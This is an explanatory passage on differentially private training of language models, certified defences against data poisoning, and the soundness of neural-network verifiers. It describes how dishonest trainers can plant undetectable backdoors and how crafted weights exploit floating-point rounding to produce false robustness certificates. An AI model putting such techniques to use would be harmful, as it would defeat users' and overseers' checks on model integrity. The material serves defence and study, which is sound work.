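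For a fixed amount of computation, the best private model is usually at least ten times smaller than the best non-private one. At 10²² arithmetic operations, the private model has about 100 million parameters instead of about 10 billion. The saved computation goes into larger batches. Non-private training typically uses about 20 tokens per parameter, while McKenna and colleagues recommend between 1,000 and 100,000 for ε between 1 and 10. VaultGemma used about 53,000. Google chose VaultGemma's settings with a refined version of their scaling laws, which predicted the final loss to within 1%.

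More computation eventually stops helping. When σ is well above 1, the privacy measure μ from the previous section is roughly $q\sqrt T/\sigma$ for T steps, where q = B/n is the chance that a batch includes a given example. Rearranging gives

$$\frac{\sigma}{B}\approx\frac{\sqrt T}{n\mu}$$

In this range, doubling the batch size doubles the noise needed for the same guarantee, so the noise in each step stays the same relative to the batch size. Only more data or a weaker guarantee reduces it. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, McKenna and colleagues found little benefit in going beyond about 10²⁰ operations and 114 million parameters. They estimate that training a billion-parameter model optimally could require data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations.

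### Limits from theory

Bassily, Smith and Thakurta proved in 2014 that on some convex training problems, any private algorithm's average loss must exceed the best possible loss by at least roughly √d/(nε), where d is the number of parameters, n is the number of records, and the losses and weights are suitably scaled. For a billion parameters and ε = 2, this gap is about 0.8 with 20,000 records and about 0.000001 with 12.7 billion records. The bound describes the hardest convex problems, and neural network training is not convex, so these figures only illustrate how much a large dataset helps.

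A newer result concerns DP-SGD itself. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, consider one pass through shuffled data in M batches. They prove that at least one of these must hold:

$$\sigma\ge\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\ln M}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \kappa\ge\frac{1}{\sqrt 8}\left(1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{4\pi\ln M}}\right)$$

Here κ measures how far the best membership inference attack is from random guessing. It is the largest distance between the curve of the attacker's two error rates and the straight line that guessing produces.

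The bound comes from a simple attack. Suppose the attacker knows all the other records and sees every noisy update. Subtracting the known records' contributions leaves M noise values, one of which is raised by the clipping norm if the target was in the data. The attacker answers "yes" if any value exceeds that norm. When σ equals $1/\sqrt{2\ln M}$, noise alone triggers a "yes" with probability at most $1/\sqrt{4\pi\ln M}$, or 9% for 10,000 batches. If the target is present, its own batch exceeds the threshold half the time. The gap between the two rates, divided by √2, gives the bound on κ.

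Ertan and van Dijk extend the result to independent sampling, up to a constant factor, and report that noise at the threshold substantially reduced accuracy in their experiments. The theorem is less restrictive than the paper's title suggests. With 100,000 batches, the threshold for σ is 0.21, well below VaultGemma's 0.614. For a dataset of 100 million records, using less noise than the threshold only forces ε to be at least about 1, a guarantee many people would still consider strong. The theorem limits very strong guarantees, and it assumes an attacker who sees every update.

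### Rare cases must be memorised

Differentially private training loses accuracy by limiting memorisation as well as by adding noise. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that accurate models have to memorise some individual examples. He counts an example's label as memorised if a model trained on that example predicts the label, but a model trained without the example is unlikely to.

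Many kinds of data have a long tail of rare subgroups. Photographs of birds, for instance, include unusual species seen from unusual angles, and a training set of n images will contain many such subgroups only once. Memorising that single example helps with future photographs if the subgroup makes up about 1/n of all bird photographs, but gains almost nothing if the image is a one-off. A learner cannot tell from one example which kind it has, so the most accurate strategy is to memorise both kinds.

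Feldman proves that a model's expected error exceeds the best possible error by at least τ times the expected number of one-off examples it gets wrong. A one-off is the only training example from its subgroup, and τ is the average true frequency of such subgroups. In his example, there are n = 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subgroups, and the i-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then one-offs, and τ is about 0.47/n. With ten classes, a learner that does not memorise has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the optimum of 15%.

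The definition of DP limits memorisation directly. Suppose a model trained without an example would guess its label correctly 10% of the time. Ignoring δ, including the example can raise this to at most 27% with ε = 1, and to 74% with ε = 2. Feldman adds that the loss of accuracy can be disproportionately large for groups that are rare in the data.

The argument holds only if the rest of the data doesn't reveal the rare labels. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets. But *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features. If so, Feldman's estimate leaves out part of what a model loses by not memorising such examples.

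### Private models invent more

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that when private models haven't learned a fact, they tend to generate false information instead of leaving it out.

They fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model whose training data ends in 2020, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 355 newer ones on AI and science. The fine-tuned models then generated articles from their titles. FactScore, an automated method, split each generated article into single claims and checked them against the real article. The table gives the average percentage of supported claims.

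| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9 | 50.4 |
| VaultGemma 1B | 43.2 | 39.5 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 27.7 | 39.1 |

With ε = 8, fine-tuning on the AI articles did not improve GPT-J. VaultGemma did no better on the science articles than GPT-2, which had almost certainly never seen them. Human judges checked 30 of the AI topics and also found more unsupported claims with DP. In the better half of the sample, the average share of supported claims fell from 54% to 32%. Human and automated judgements often differed on individual claims, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

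Ramesh and colleagues suspect that noise spreads the model's probability over more possible next words, making it more likely to choose a wrong one. Fine-tuning GPT-J with DP did not noticeably impair its recall of facts it had already learned.

They also tested how often a fact must appear in the training data for a model to learn it, using invented facts such as the capital of a fictional country. Without noise, a pretrained GPT-2 learned facts that occurred once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30, a fact had to occur 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below the model learned none of them. These thresholds probably don't carry over to large-scale training, because the invented facts came to only 580 sentences per pass, while VaultGemma's very large batches average out far more of the noise.

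### Secrets that occur more than once

Because VaultGemma's unit of privacy is a single sequence, its guarantee weakens quickly for repeated information. Google says in its announcement of *VaultGemma* that the model can generally provide a fact if many training sequences contain relevant information. Even a secret in a single document may lack meaningful protection, because Google's sampling allowed up to seven copies of a document, and for seven copies the guarantee permits a probability ratio of up to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million.

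Actual leakage can be far below what the theorem permits. Noor and colleagues fine-tuned four small language models on data containing 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each repeated between 1 and 50 times. They prompted the models with the text that had preceded each secret. Without privacy protection, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B revealed at least half of the secrets that occurred ten times. Clipping gradients without adding noise raised this threshold from ten repetitions to 50 for Llama and 20 for Gemma 2. With DP-SGD at ε = 5, the attacks recovered no secrets from any model, even when a secret was repeated 50 times in the data.

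At 50 repetitions, the formal bound on the ratio is e²⁵⁰, so the result is evidence about particular attacks, not a guarantee. Only 80 secrets occurred 50 times, so the true leakage rate could still be a few percent.

The guarantee also covers only the data used in private training. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026) found that test secrets added to VaultGemma during later fine-tuning were still exposed. Private training doesn't protect prompts either, so if a company pastes a customer's file into one, the model can repeat it to whoever reads the output.

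### The dispute over public pretraining

Most developers avoid much of the accuracy loss by training a model on public data without DP, then using DP only to fine-tune it on private data. Without public data, accuracy can be poor. Cyffers cites an accuracy of 39.2% on ImageNet for a fully private model with ε = 8, compared with about 90% for the best non-private models.

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini criticised public pretraining in a position paper, and Cyffers repeats their main objections. One is that data on the open web can still pose privacy risks. For example, a patent may list an inventor's contact details, but the inventor can still object if a language model repeats them in an unrelated context. Another is that the usual experiments are too easy. Researchers pretrain on ImageNet and then treat CIFAR-10 as the private dataset, although the two overlap, so good results are weak evidence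 of how well the method works on data that really is private. A third is that public pretraining favours large models that people can't run on their own devices, so they have to send private data to a provider.

As defenders of public pretraining can point out, it doesn't weaken the guarantee for the private data, provided none of that data was also in the public set. A hospital's patients get the same protection whether or not the original model memorised somebody's blog. But the blogger gets no protection, and calling the finished model "private" hides this difference. VaultGemma avoids the problem by using DP from the start, which lowers its benchmark scores.

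*Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) uses part of the privacy budget to choose which public sources to pretrain on. On a collection of mathematical web pages, this lowered perplexity (a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token) by about 13% at ε = 1 compared with an equal mix of sources. A better mix makes private training more effective, but it doesn't protect people whose information is in the public data.

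### Protecting only the outputs

DP-SGD protects against an attacker who has the model's weights, but many companies let users see only the generated text. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) presents a weaker guarantee designed for this situation.

The system creates 128 overlapping subsets of the private data, with each record in exactly half of them, and fine-tunes a small add-on to a public model on each subset. One subset, chosen at random, is the "real" one, and the guarantee limits what the outputs reveal about which subset that is. For each new token, the public model proposes candidates and all 128 fine-tuned versions vote. If they agree, the token reveals nothing about which subset is real and needs no noise. Otherwise, the system adds noise to the real version's vote in proportion to the disagreement.

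If each token may leak at most b units of information, T tokens leak at most bT. For small leaks, an attacker who starts with a 50% chance of guessing whether a record is in the real selection succeeds with a probability p that satisfies

$$2\left(p-\tfrac12\right)^2\lesssim bT$$

With b = 2⁻³² and a million tokens, p is at most 51.08%. After 100 million tokens, the bound would be about 61%, so the protection weakens with use, unlike that of a model trained with DP-SGD. In tests with a small version of GPT-2, the method kept 74% of the benefit of fine-tuning at the million-token setting. PMixED, an earlier method that gives a DP guarantee for each output, lost nearly all of its benefit by a million tokens when set to the same limit on membership inference.

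The efficiency comes from using a limit that holds only on average over the random choice of selection, whereas DP holds for every dataset and every record. This limit also doesn't stop the system from revealing a secret. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani forced some versions to memorise a test string and found a setting at which an attacker could not tell whether the real version was one of them. The system still printed the string at about the same rate in both cases. Someone's phone number could therefore appear in the output even if nobody could tell which selection contained it.

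### Audits

A privacy proof applies to an algorithm as written down, and the program that runs may differ from it. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*, review methods for testing the program itself. An auditor runs training with and without chosen test records and attacks the results. Because DP limits the attacker's true-positive rate (TPR) for a given false-positive rate (FPR), a successful attack proves a minimum for ε:

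$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\ln\frac{\mathrm{TPR}-\delta}{\mathrm{FPR}}$$

An attack that identifies 30% of members with a 1% false positive rate shows that ε is at least 3.4. If the developer claimed an ε of 2, the proof or the program is wrong. Auditors estimate the two rates from a limited number of trials, so in practice they replace them with confidence bounds.

The true ε lies between the audited value, which is a lower bound, and the proven value, which is an upper bound. For simple algorithms that add noise to a single result, the two bounds can nearly meet. For realistic uses of DP-SGD, they remain far apart, even with strong attackers. Part of the gap may come from weak attacks, and part from proofs that assume an attacker sees every intermediate model. Some audits of DP-SGD come close to the proven bound, but they modify the training program or assume unrealistic attackers, so they can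 miss errors in the original program.

A weak attack will find no violation even in a faulty program, and Annamalai and colleagues say that most attacks on DP-SGD are weak. They therefore go too far when they write that users can be assured of the guarantee, at some level of confidence, when an audit finds no violation.

Looking inside the program is often more effective. The tool in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) runs a program twice, with identical random numbers, on two datasets that differ in one record. On the second run, it replays the noisy results from the first. Any later step that is supposed to use only those results must then behave identically, so a difference means that private data has reached that step without noise. The tool also measures how much the record changes each input to a noise-adding step and compares this with the program's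 declared maximum.

Cebere and colleagues used this approach to audit 12 open-source libraries, including Opacus, a common tool for DP-SGD, and found 13 privacy violations. They report that most violations arise where the parts of a program meet, for example when the program underestimates a record's influence or scales the noise incorrectly, and that they rarely arise in the basic noise-adding functions.

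Even when a program runs correctly, its developers may calculate ε for a different algorithm. Many shuffle their data but use the formula for independent sampling, as the previous section described. VaultGemma's developers avoided this mismatch by sampling each sequence independently, then padding or trimming every batch to a fixed size. They lost less than 2% of the batch to padding. Another solution, balls-and-bins sampling, assigns each record to one batch at random, independently of the other records. It is nearly as easy to run as shuffling, and researchers can calculate its privacy accurately.

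## Can the effect of poisoned training data be bounded?

Differential privacy limits the influence of each training record, including any that an attacker has added. In a data poisoning attack, someone adds, removes or alters training data to change how the finished model behaves. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) cites earlier work in which poisoning 0.01% of the training data was enough to plant a backdoor.

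A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when an input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. Poisoned data is one way to install it. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes two others, changing the weights directly and adding a malicious branch to the network's structure. It cites an experiment in which researchers reset all the weights and retrained on clean data. Afterwards, a structural backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time, while one stored in the weights worked less than 2% of the time.

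A poisoning certificate guarantees that a model's prediction for a given test input stays the same if an attacker changes no more than a stated number of training records.

### From pixels to training records

Randomized smoothing and differential privacy share an idea. A randomized procedure gives each possible answer some probability. If a small change to the procedure's input can alter those probabilities only slightly, an answer that is clearly the most probable will remain so after the change.

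Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, used it for the first smoothing certificates. They treated an image as a database whose records are its pixels, and added enough noise to satisfy the DP inequality for every change up to a chosen size. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the top label and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. After any allowed change, the new probabilities satisfy

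$$p_A'\ge e^{-\varepsilon}(p_A-\delta),\qquad p_B'\le e^{\varepsilon}p_B+\delta$$

The top label therefore stays ahead if

$$p_A>e^{2\varepsilon}p_B+(1+e^{\varepsilon})\delta$$

If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 and δ is 0, this works for any ε below 1.10. Cohen and colleagues later proved larger radii for Gaussian noise, but the DP argument has the advantage of not depending on what the input is.

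Rosenfeld (2020), in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, points out that smoothing applies to any function, including one that takes a whole training set and a test input, trains a classifier and returns a label. DP-SGD already adds noise during training. Labeling a fixed test input with the trained model is post-processing, so the DP inequality also limits how much one training record can change the label's probability.

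### Several poisoned records

An attacker usually plants more than one record. As with repeated secrets, each one multiplies the permitted factor by $e^{\varepsilon}$, so k records allow a factor of $e^{k\varepsilon}$, a rule called group privacy. At ε = 2, five records allow a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

Let q be the probability that a trained model gives any label other than the favourite. Ignoring δ, the favourite keeps its majority as long as $e^{k\varepsilon}q$ is below one half. At ε = 2, this requires q to be below 6.8% for one added record and below 1 in 44,000 for five. To confirm this by sampling, with a 0.1% chance of error, a developer would need 99 training runs for one record and about 304,000 for five, all giving the same label.

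Stating the guarantee by μ instead of ε again loses less. Each record then adds μ inside the bell-curve formula instead of multiplying the probability:

$$q'\le\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(q)+k\mu\big)$$

When μ is 0.5, which the earlier table equates with ε = 2, q only has to be below 0.6% to withstand five poisoned records. Confirming that takes about 1,100 runs, which is still far too many for a large model. The formula is the Gaussian smoothing bound with kμ in place of the attack distance divided by σ.

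Differential privacy also limits what poisoning can do to a single training run. Suppose clean data would produce a model with some harmful behaviour once in a million runs. At ε = 2, five planted records can raise that chance to at most 2.2%, but with seven the bound exceeds 100% and so gives no guarantee.

### Smoothing over labels

Rosenfeld's own method covers attackers who can change training labels but not the inputs. It flips labels at random, trains on the result and takes a vote over many such flips. Training a network thousands of times would be impractical, so the method takes features from an existing network and fits only a linear classifier on top. With two classes labelled 0 and 1, the prediction for a test input is 1 when

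$$\sum_i\alpha_i y_i\ge\tfrac12$$

where the $y_i$ are the training labels and the weights $\alpha_i$ depend only on the features. A standard inequality bounds how often random flips push this sum across the threshold, so the method needs no sampling and its certificates have no chance of error.

Rosenfeld certified 75% accuracy at telling handwritten 1s from 7s against an attacker who flips 4% of the training labels. With that many labels flipped, an undefended network did worse than guessing.

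### Voting over separate parts of the data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit each record's influence without any randomness:

1. Assign each record to one of k parts by a fixed rule that looks only at that record. For images, they used the sum of the pixel values.
2. Train one model on each part, with a fixed random seed so that the same data always produces the same model.
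3. Return the label that gets the most votes.

The rule must ignore the other records, because otherwise one insertion could move many records to different parts.

Adding or removing a record affects only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. Suppose 250 models vote, with 160 for the winner, 60 for the runner-up and 30 spread across other answers. Fifty added or removed records can at worst produce a tie at 110, so the answer withstands 50 such changes, or 49 if the tie would go to the runner-up. An altered record may land in a different part of the training data, so it counts as one removal and one addition. The answer therefore withstands only about 25 altered records.

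The developer does not need a clean dataset. If up to 50 records were planted, the certificate shows that the model would have given the same answer without them.

Here the damage grows in proportion to the number of poisoned records, while under group privacy it grows exponentially. However, accuracy is lower because each model learns from less data. With 250 parts, each model sees only about 200 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The table gives results on CIFAR-10, and its last column shows the number of changes at which certified accuracy falls to 50%.

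| Attack | Models | Accuracy without attack (%) | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images added or removed | 50 | 70.2 | 9 |
| Images added or removed | 250 | 55.7 | 5 |
| Images added or removed | 1,000 | 44.5 | – |
| Labels flipped | 50 | 90.9 | 25 |
| Labels flipped | 250 | 90.3 | 124 |
| Labels flipped | 1,000 | 89.0 | 392 |

Nine images are 0.018% of the training set, so the general guarantee is weak. The results for flipped labels are much better because the attacker cannot change the images. All the models can therefore share features learned from the full set of unlabelled images, and only the labels need to be split among them. The method also does better on easy data such as MNIST, where 3,000 models withstood 509 added or removed images with an accuracy of 93.4%.

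### Results from 2026

The vote count assumes that one poisoned record can make a model give any answer. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many label flips it takes to change each model's answer. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2, and each needs at least 50 flips. An attacker has to change at least three models, which takes at least 150 flips, while the standard count assumes that three flips could be enough.

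They find these numbers using a mathematical description of infinitely wide networks. In the simplest two-class case, the prediction is again a weighted sum of the training labels, so the attacker's best strategy is to flip the labels that contribute most until the sum changes sign. On CIFAR-10, splitting the data more finely weakened the guarantee. For correctly classified images, ten models withstood a median of 219 flips, compared with 173 for 1,000 models. The certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks. A network of ordinary width behaves slightly differently, and the difference shrinks slowly as the width grows.

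*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) also extends voting to networks of connected items, using a rule that puts each connection or label in exactly one part of the data.

For language models, Ghitu and Wicker separate two guarantees: that the output does not change at all, and that an attacker cannot force a particular harmful output. Suppose 100 models vote on the next word, with 50 votes for one word, 45 for another and 5 for a harmful one. Adding or removing three records could change the winner. To make the harmful word win, an attacker has to take votes from both leaders until the count is 34 to 33 to 33, which requires 29 records. In experiments with models that call outside software, they certified some calls against changes to as much as 0.5% of the fine-tuning data. Generating text is slow because every model has to run for every token.

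### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Poisoning certificates help only if whoever trains the model follows the procedure. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays another company to train its loan classifier. They show that a dishonest trainer can keep a secret key and use it to get any rejected application approved by slightly changing a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

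Their first construction works for any model and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trainer adds a component that looks for a valid signature hidden in the small details of the input and changes the output if it finds one. Someone who can only query the model has no efficient way to find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Seeing some backdoored inputs does not help an outsider make new ones. An inspector who can read the weights might still notice the signature-checking component.

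The second construction withstands inspection even by someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to simple networks whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, but draws the first-layer weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Telling these weights apart from truly random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

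This result also limits certification. Suppose an efficient and sound verifier could certify many predictions of honestly trained networks of this type, at a radius large enough to cover the backdoor's changes. In a backdoored network, every input has an adversarial example within that radius, so the verifier could certify none of its predictions. Running the verifier would therefore reveal the backdoor, contradicting the proof that no efficient test can detect it. This argument does not apply to randomized smoothing, which certifies a new, smoothed classifier rather than the one the trainer supplied. But Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a trainer who knows how much noise the user will add can design a backdoor that still works despite that noise.

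An attacker who supplies only data has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. The attacker can install only a trigger rule that training can learn from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction. However, the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and a careful attacker may never reveal any.

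### Do the assumptions still hold?

The undetectability proofs rest on unproven assumptions that certain problems are hard, and AI systems have recently found new attacks on some of these problems. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected systems, but they said the US government's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. The first construction still works because it needs only one secure signature scheme, and those standards include several.

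The second construction assumes that the continuous learning with errors problem is hard. Its difficulty comes from problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a new quantum algorithm attacks some lattices with extra algebraic structure, but it is far from practical. The group reports no improved attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and says that other new results strengthen the case for them. Continuous learning with errors uses unstructured lattices, so the evidence for this construction is, if anything, stronger than before.

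Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. It relies on the difficulty of finding a planted clique, a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph. This assumption provides weaker security, because long-known algorithms solve the problem in much less than exponential time.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

It may be possible to prevent or disable a backdoor even if the user cannot detect it. A trainer could prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed algorithm with random numbers that it did not choose alone. This proof takes considerably more computation than training itself, and it does not help a customer who relies on the trainer to choose the algorithm. Further training on clean data is not a reliable remedy either. Goldwasser and colleagues show that signature-based backdoors can survive it.

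Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan propose another approach in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025). Suppose the correct output is a linear function f of the input, and the supplied model is right on 99% of random inputs. To evaluate an input x, the user picks a random r, queries the model at x + r and at r, and subtracts the second answer from the first:

$$f(x+r)-f(r)=f(x)$$

Each query looks random on its own, so a trigger hidden in x has no effect, and the result is wrong at most about 2% of the time. Repeating this with new values of r and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. The user doesn't need to know whether there was a backdoor. But the method works only if the correct answers follow a simple known pattern, such as a linear or polynomial function, and nobody knows of such a pattern for tasks like recognising objects in photographs.

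## Does a correct certificate make a deployed system secure?

The certificates described so far are theorems about a mathematical network and a stated set of changes. A deployed system runs a program that approximates that network, and attackers may make changes outside the stated set. The system can therefore fail even when its certificate is correct.

### Rounded numbers

Most proofs about networks use exact real numbers. Deployed networks usually use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about seven significant digits, and round the result of every operation. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) give the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 1. 32-bit arithmetic returns 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 needs 25 significant binary digits and the format keeps only 24. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives the right answer. Parallel hardware can add the same numbers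 in different orders, so one network can give slightly different outputs on two machines, or even in two runs on the same machine.

Rounding can also break properties that are obvious in exact arithmetic. For example, the activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x grows. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that the 32-bit version can decrease. When x rises from 15 to about 15.000003, the output falls from 0.9375 to 0.93749994.

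### False certificates

Such tiny errors can make a certificate false. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that contradicted the robustness results of a complete verifier. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) extended this work to violations of certificates for actual test inputs.

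Randomized smoothing has the same weakness. Its proof treats the noise as a perfectly smooth bell curve, but a computer can only draw from a finite list of values. A classifier could then tell the noisy copies of two neighbouring images apart, which the proof assumes is impossible. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives an example where smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26 although an adversarial example lies at a distance of 0.8. It also demonstrates false certificates on CIFAR-10.

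Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much this matters for certificates based on a Lipschitz constant. He attacked a certifier that other researchers had formally verified and that computes in exact fractions, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network itself. For three ordinary image classifiers, he found false certificates only at L2 radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. He also searched around every certified test image at the radii people use (0.14 to 0.3) and found none.

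The result changed when Murray assumed that an attacker controls the weights. The attacker can choose weights so that very large internal values cancel in exact arithmetic but leave rounding errors when the network runs. The certifier cannot detect this, because the network has hardly changed in exact arithmetic. The altered digit classifier kept 98.3% accuracy, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found another ordinary 8-bit image within the radius that the running network labelled differently. For the altered CIFAR-10 classifier, 370 certificates (7.9%) were false. The search can miss cases, so the true numbers may be higher.

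Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. Such a network can be harmless in exact arithmetic and on the developer's machine but misclassify most inputs on the customer's. None of the verifiers they tested gave correct bounds for the deployed versions. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic does not help, because it then describes the theoretical network more accurately, not the deployed one.

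Rounding therefore poses little risk to a developer who trained the network in the ordinary way, but a much greater risk to a customer who receives the weights from someone else, as in the backdoor attacks described in the previous section.

### Making certificates cover rounding

Voráček and Hein repair randomized smoothing for inputs with a fixed set of values, such as 8-bit images. Their sound version runs at essentially the same speed as the original, needs only a source of fair coin flips, and gave very similar certificates for the classifiers they tested.

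For other methods, rounding affects both the certifier's calculation and the network's. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* uses interval arithmetic to make the certifier's calculation safe, computing a lower and an upper limit for each result and rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. The network's rounding needs a separate bound. Using a larger Lipschitz constant is not enough, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are.

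Murray therefore keeps the Lipschitz constant K of the exact network and adds an allowance for rounding. In simplified form, suppose rounding changes the margin by at most D for every input within distance ε. The computed margin at the original input may be too high by D, and the one at the altered input too low by D, so the certificate is safe if

$$\text{computed margin}\;>\;K\varepsilon+2D$$

Murray's certifier rejected every certificate that his search had refuted, and it needs only milliseconds per input on an ordinary processor. Allowing for rounding error reduced certified accuracy only slightly, except on the CIFAR-10 model. Murray recovered most of that model's loss by measuring its rounding errors in higher precision before deployment. The standard version of ERAN, the only other public tool he knows of that handles rounding in networks of this size, certified almost nothing on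 four of five models.

Murray proved his theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier he ran is a separate Python program that has no such proof. The theory covers networks with activation functions, such as ReLU, that involve no rounding, and hardware that follows the usual floating-point standard.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

Verifiers are complicated programs and have ordinary bugs too. Ladner and colleagues list the incorrect results of each tool in the 2026 competition:

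| Tool | Incorrect results | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | Most benchmarks it attempted |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on image distortions, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generator |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, Bright and n2v had no errors. Agate is an early version that its developer describes as unfinished. The error counts include cases where a tool reported a counterexample but did not provide a valid one, so not every error is a false proof.

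False proofs can also be missing from the table. When two tools disagree, the organisers believe the one that supplies a valid counterexample, so a false proof goes unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. In 2023 the verifier Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, reported proofs for all of a vision transformer benchmark on which nobody had found any counterexamples. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

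One remedy is to test verifiers on problems with known answers. The SAT ReLU benchmark translates 100 logical formulas into networks. Half of the formulas have a solution, so half of the properties are false. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) instead hid known counterexamples in networks by training each network to misclassify certain chosen inputs and resist attacks everywhere else. Attacks rarely find the counterexamples because they lie extremely close to the decision boundary, around 0.0003 to 0.0007 away in the two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined. The researchers kept only the counterexamples that survived an attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, which left 206 in 26 small networks.

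Any proof for these inputs must be wrong, and the benchmark exposed false proofs from three established verifiers: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. The first two made the same mistake because they share a software library. For layers that average small windows of an image, the library computed wrong bounds without warning when neighbouring windows overlapped or had gaps between them, because it assumed they never did. Its developers have since fixed the error. Since tools that share code can share its errors, their agreement is weak evidence that a proof is correct.

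Even a benchmark with known answers can be a poor test of a verification tool if those answers are predictable. Kaulen and colleagues note that every SoundnessBench instance in the 2025 competition had a counterexample, so a tool could have avoided all errors by never claiming a proof. The 2026 version has 60 instances, and five tools each proved 14 of them.

### Counterexamples that depend on rounding

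Rounding also complicates the judging. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the stated conditions by up to a small tolerance. That tolerance changed the problem, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another correctly refuted the relaxed one.

Since 2026, the input of a counterexample has to satisfy the conditions exactly. The organisers then run the network on it with one fixed version of the software. If the output also meets the conditions exactly, the counterexample counts and can show that another tool's proof is wrong. If the output misses by up to 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result cannot be used against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. The reference run also uses rounded arithmetic, so it makes borderline verdicts repeatable but cannot establish what the network would output in exact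 arithmetic.

### Proofs that another program can check

A counterexample is easy to check, but a verifier's claim that none exists is not, and verifiers are usually too large to fully verify. Instead, the verifier can output a proof that a much simpler program can check.

For a ReLU network, the proof follows the case splits of branch and bound. Take the earlier example, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the claim that y is at most 2.5. The verifier assumes that y is greater than 2.5 and derives a contradiction in every case. When both ReLUs are active, y = 2x₁, and x₁ is at most 1. Doubling that inequality gives

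$$2.5<y=2x_1\le 2$$

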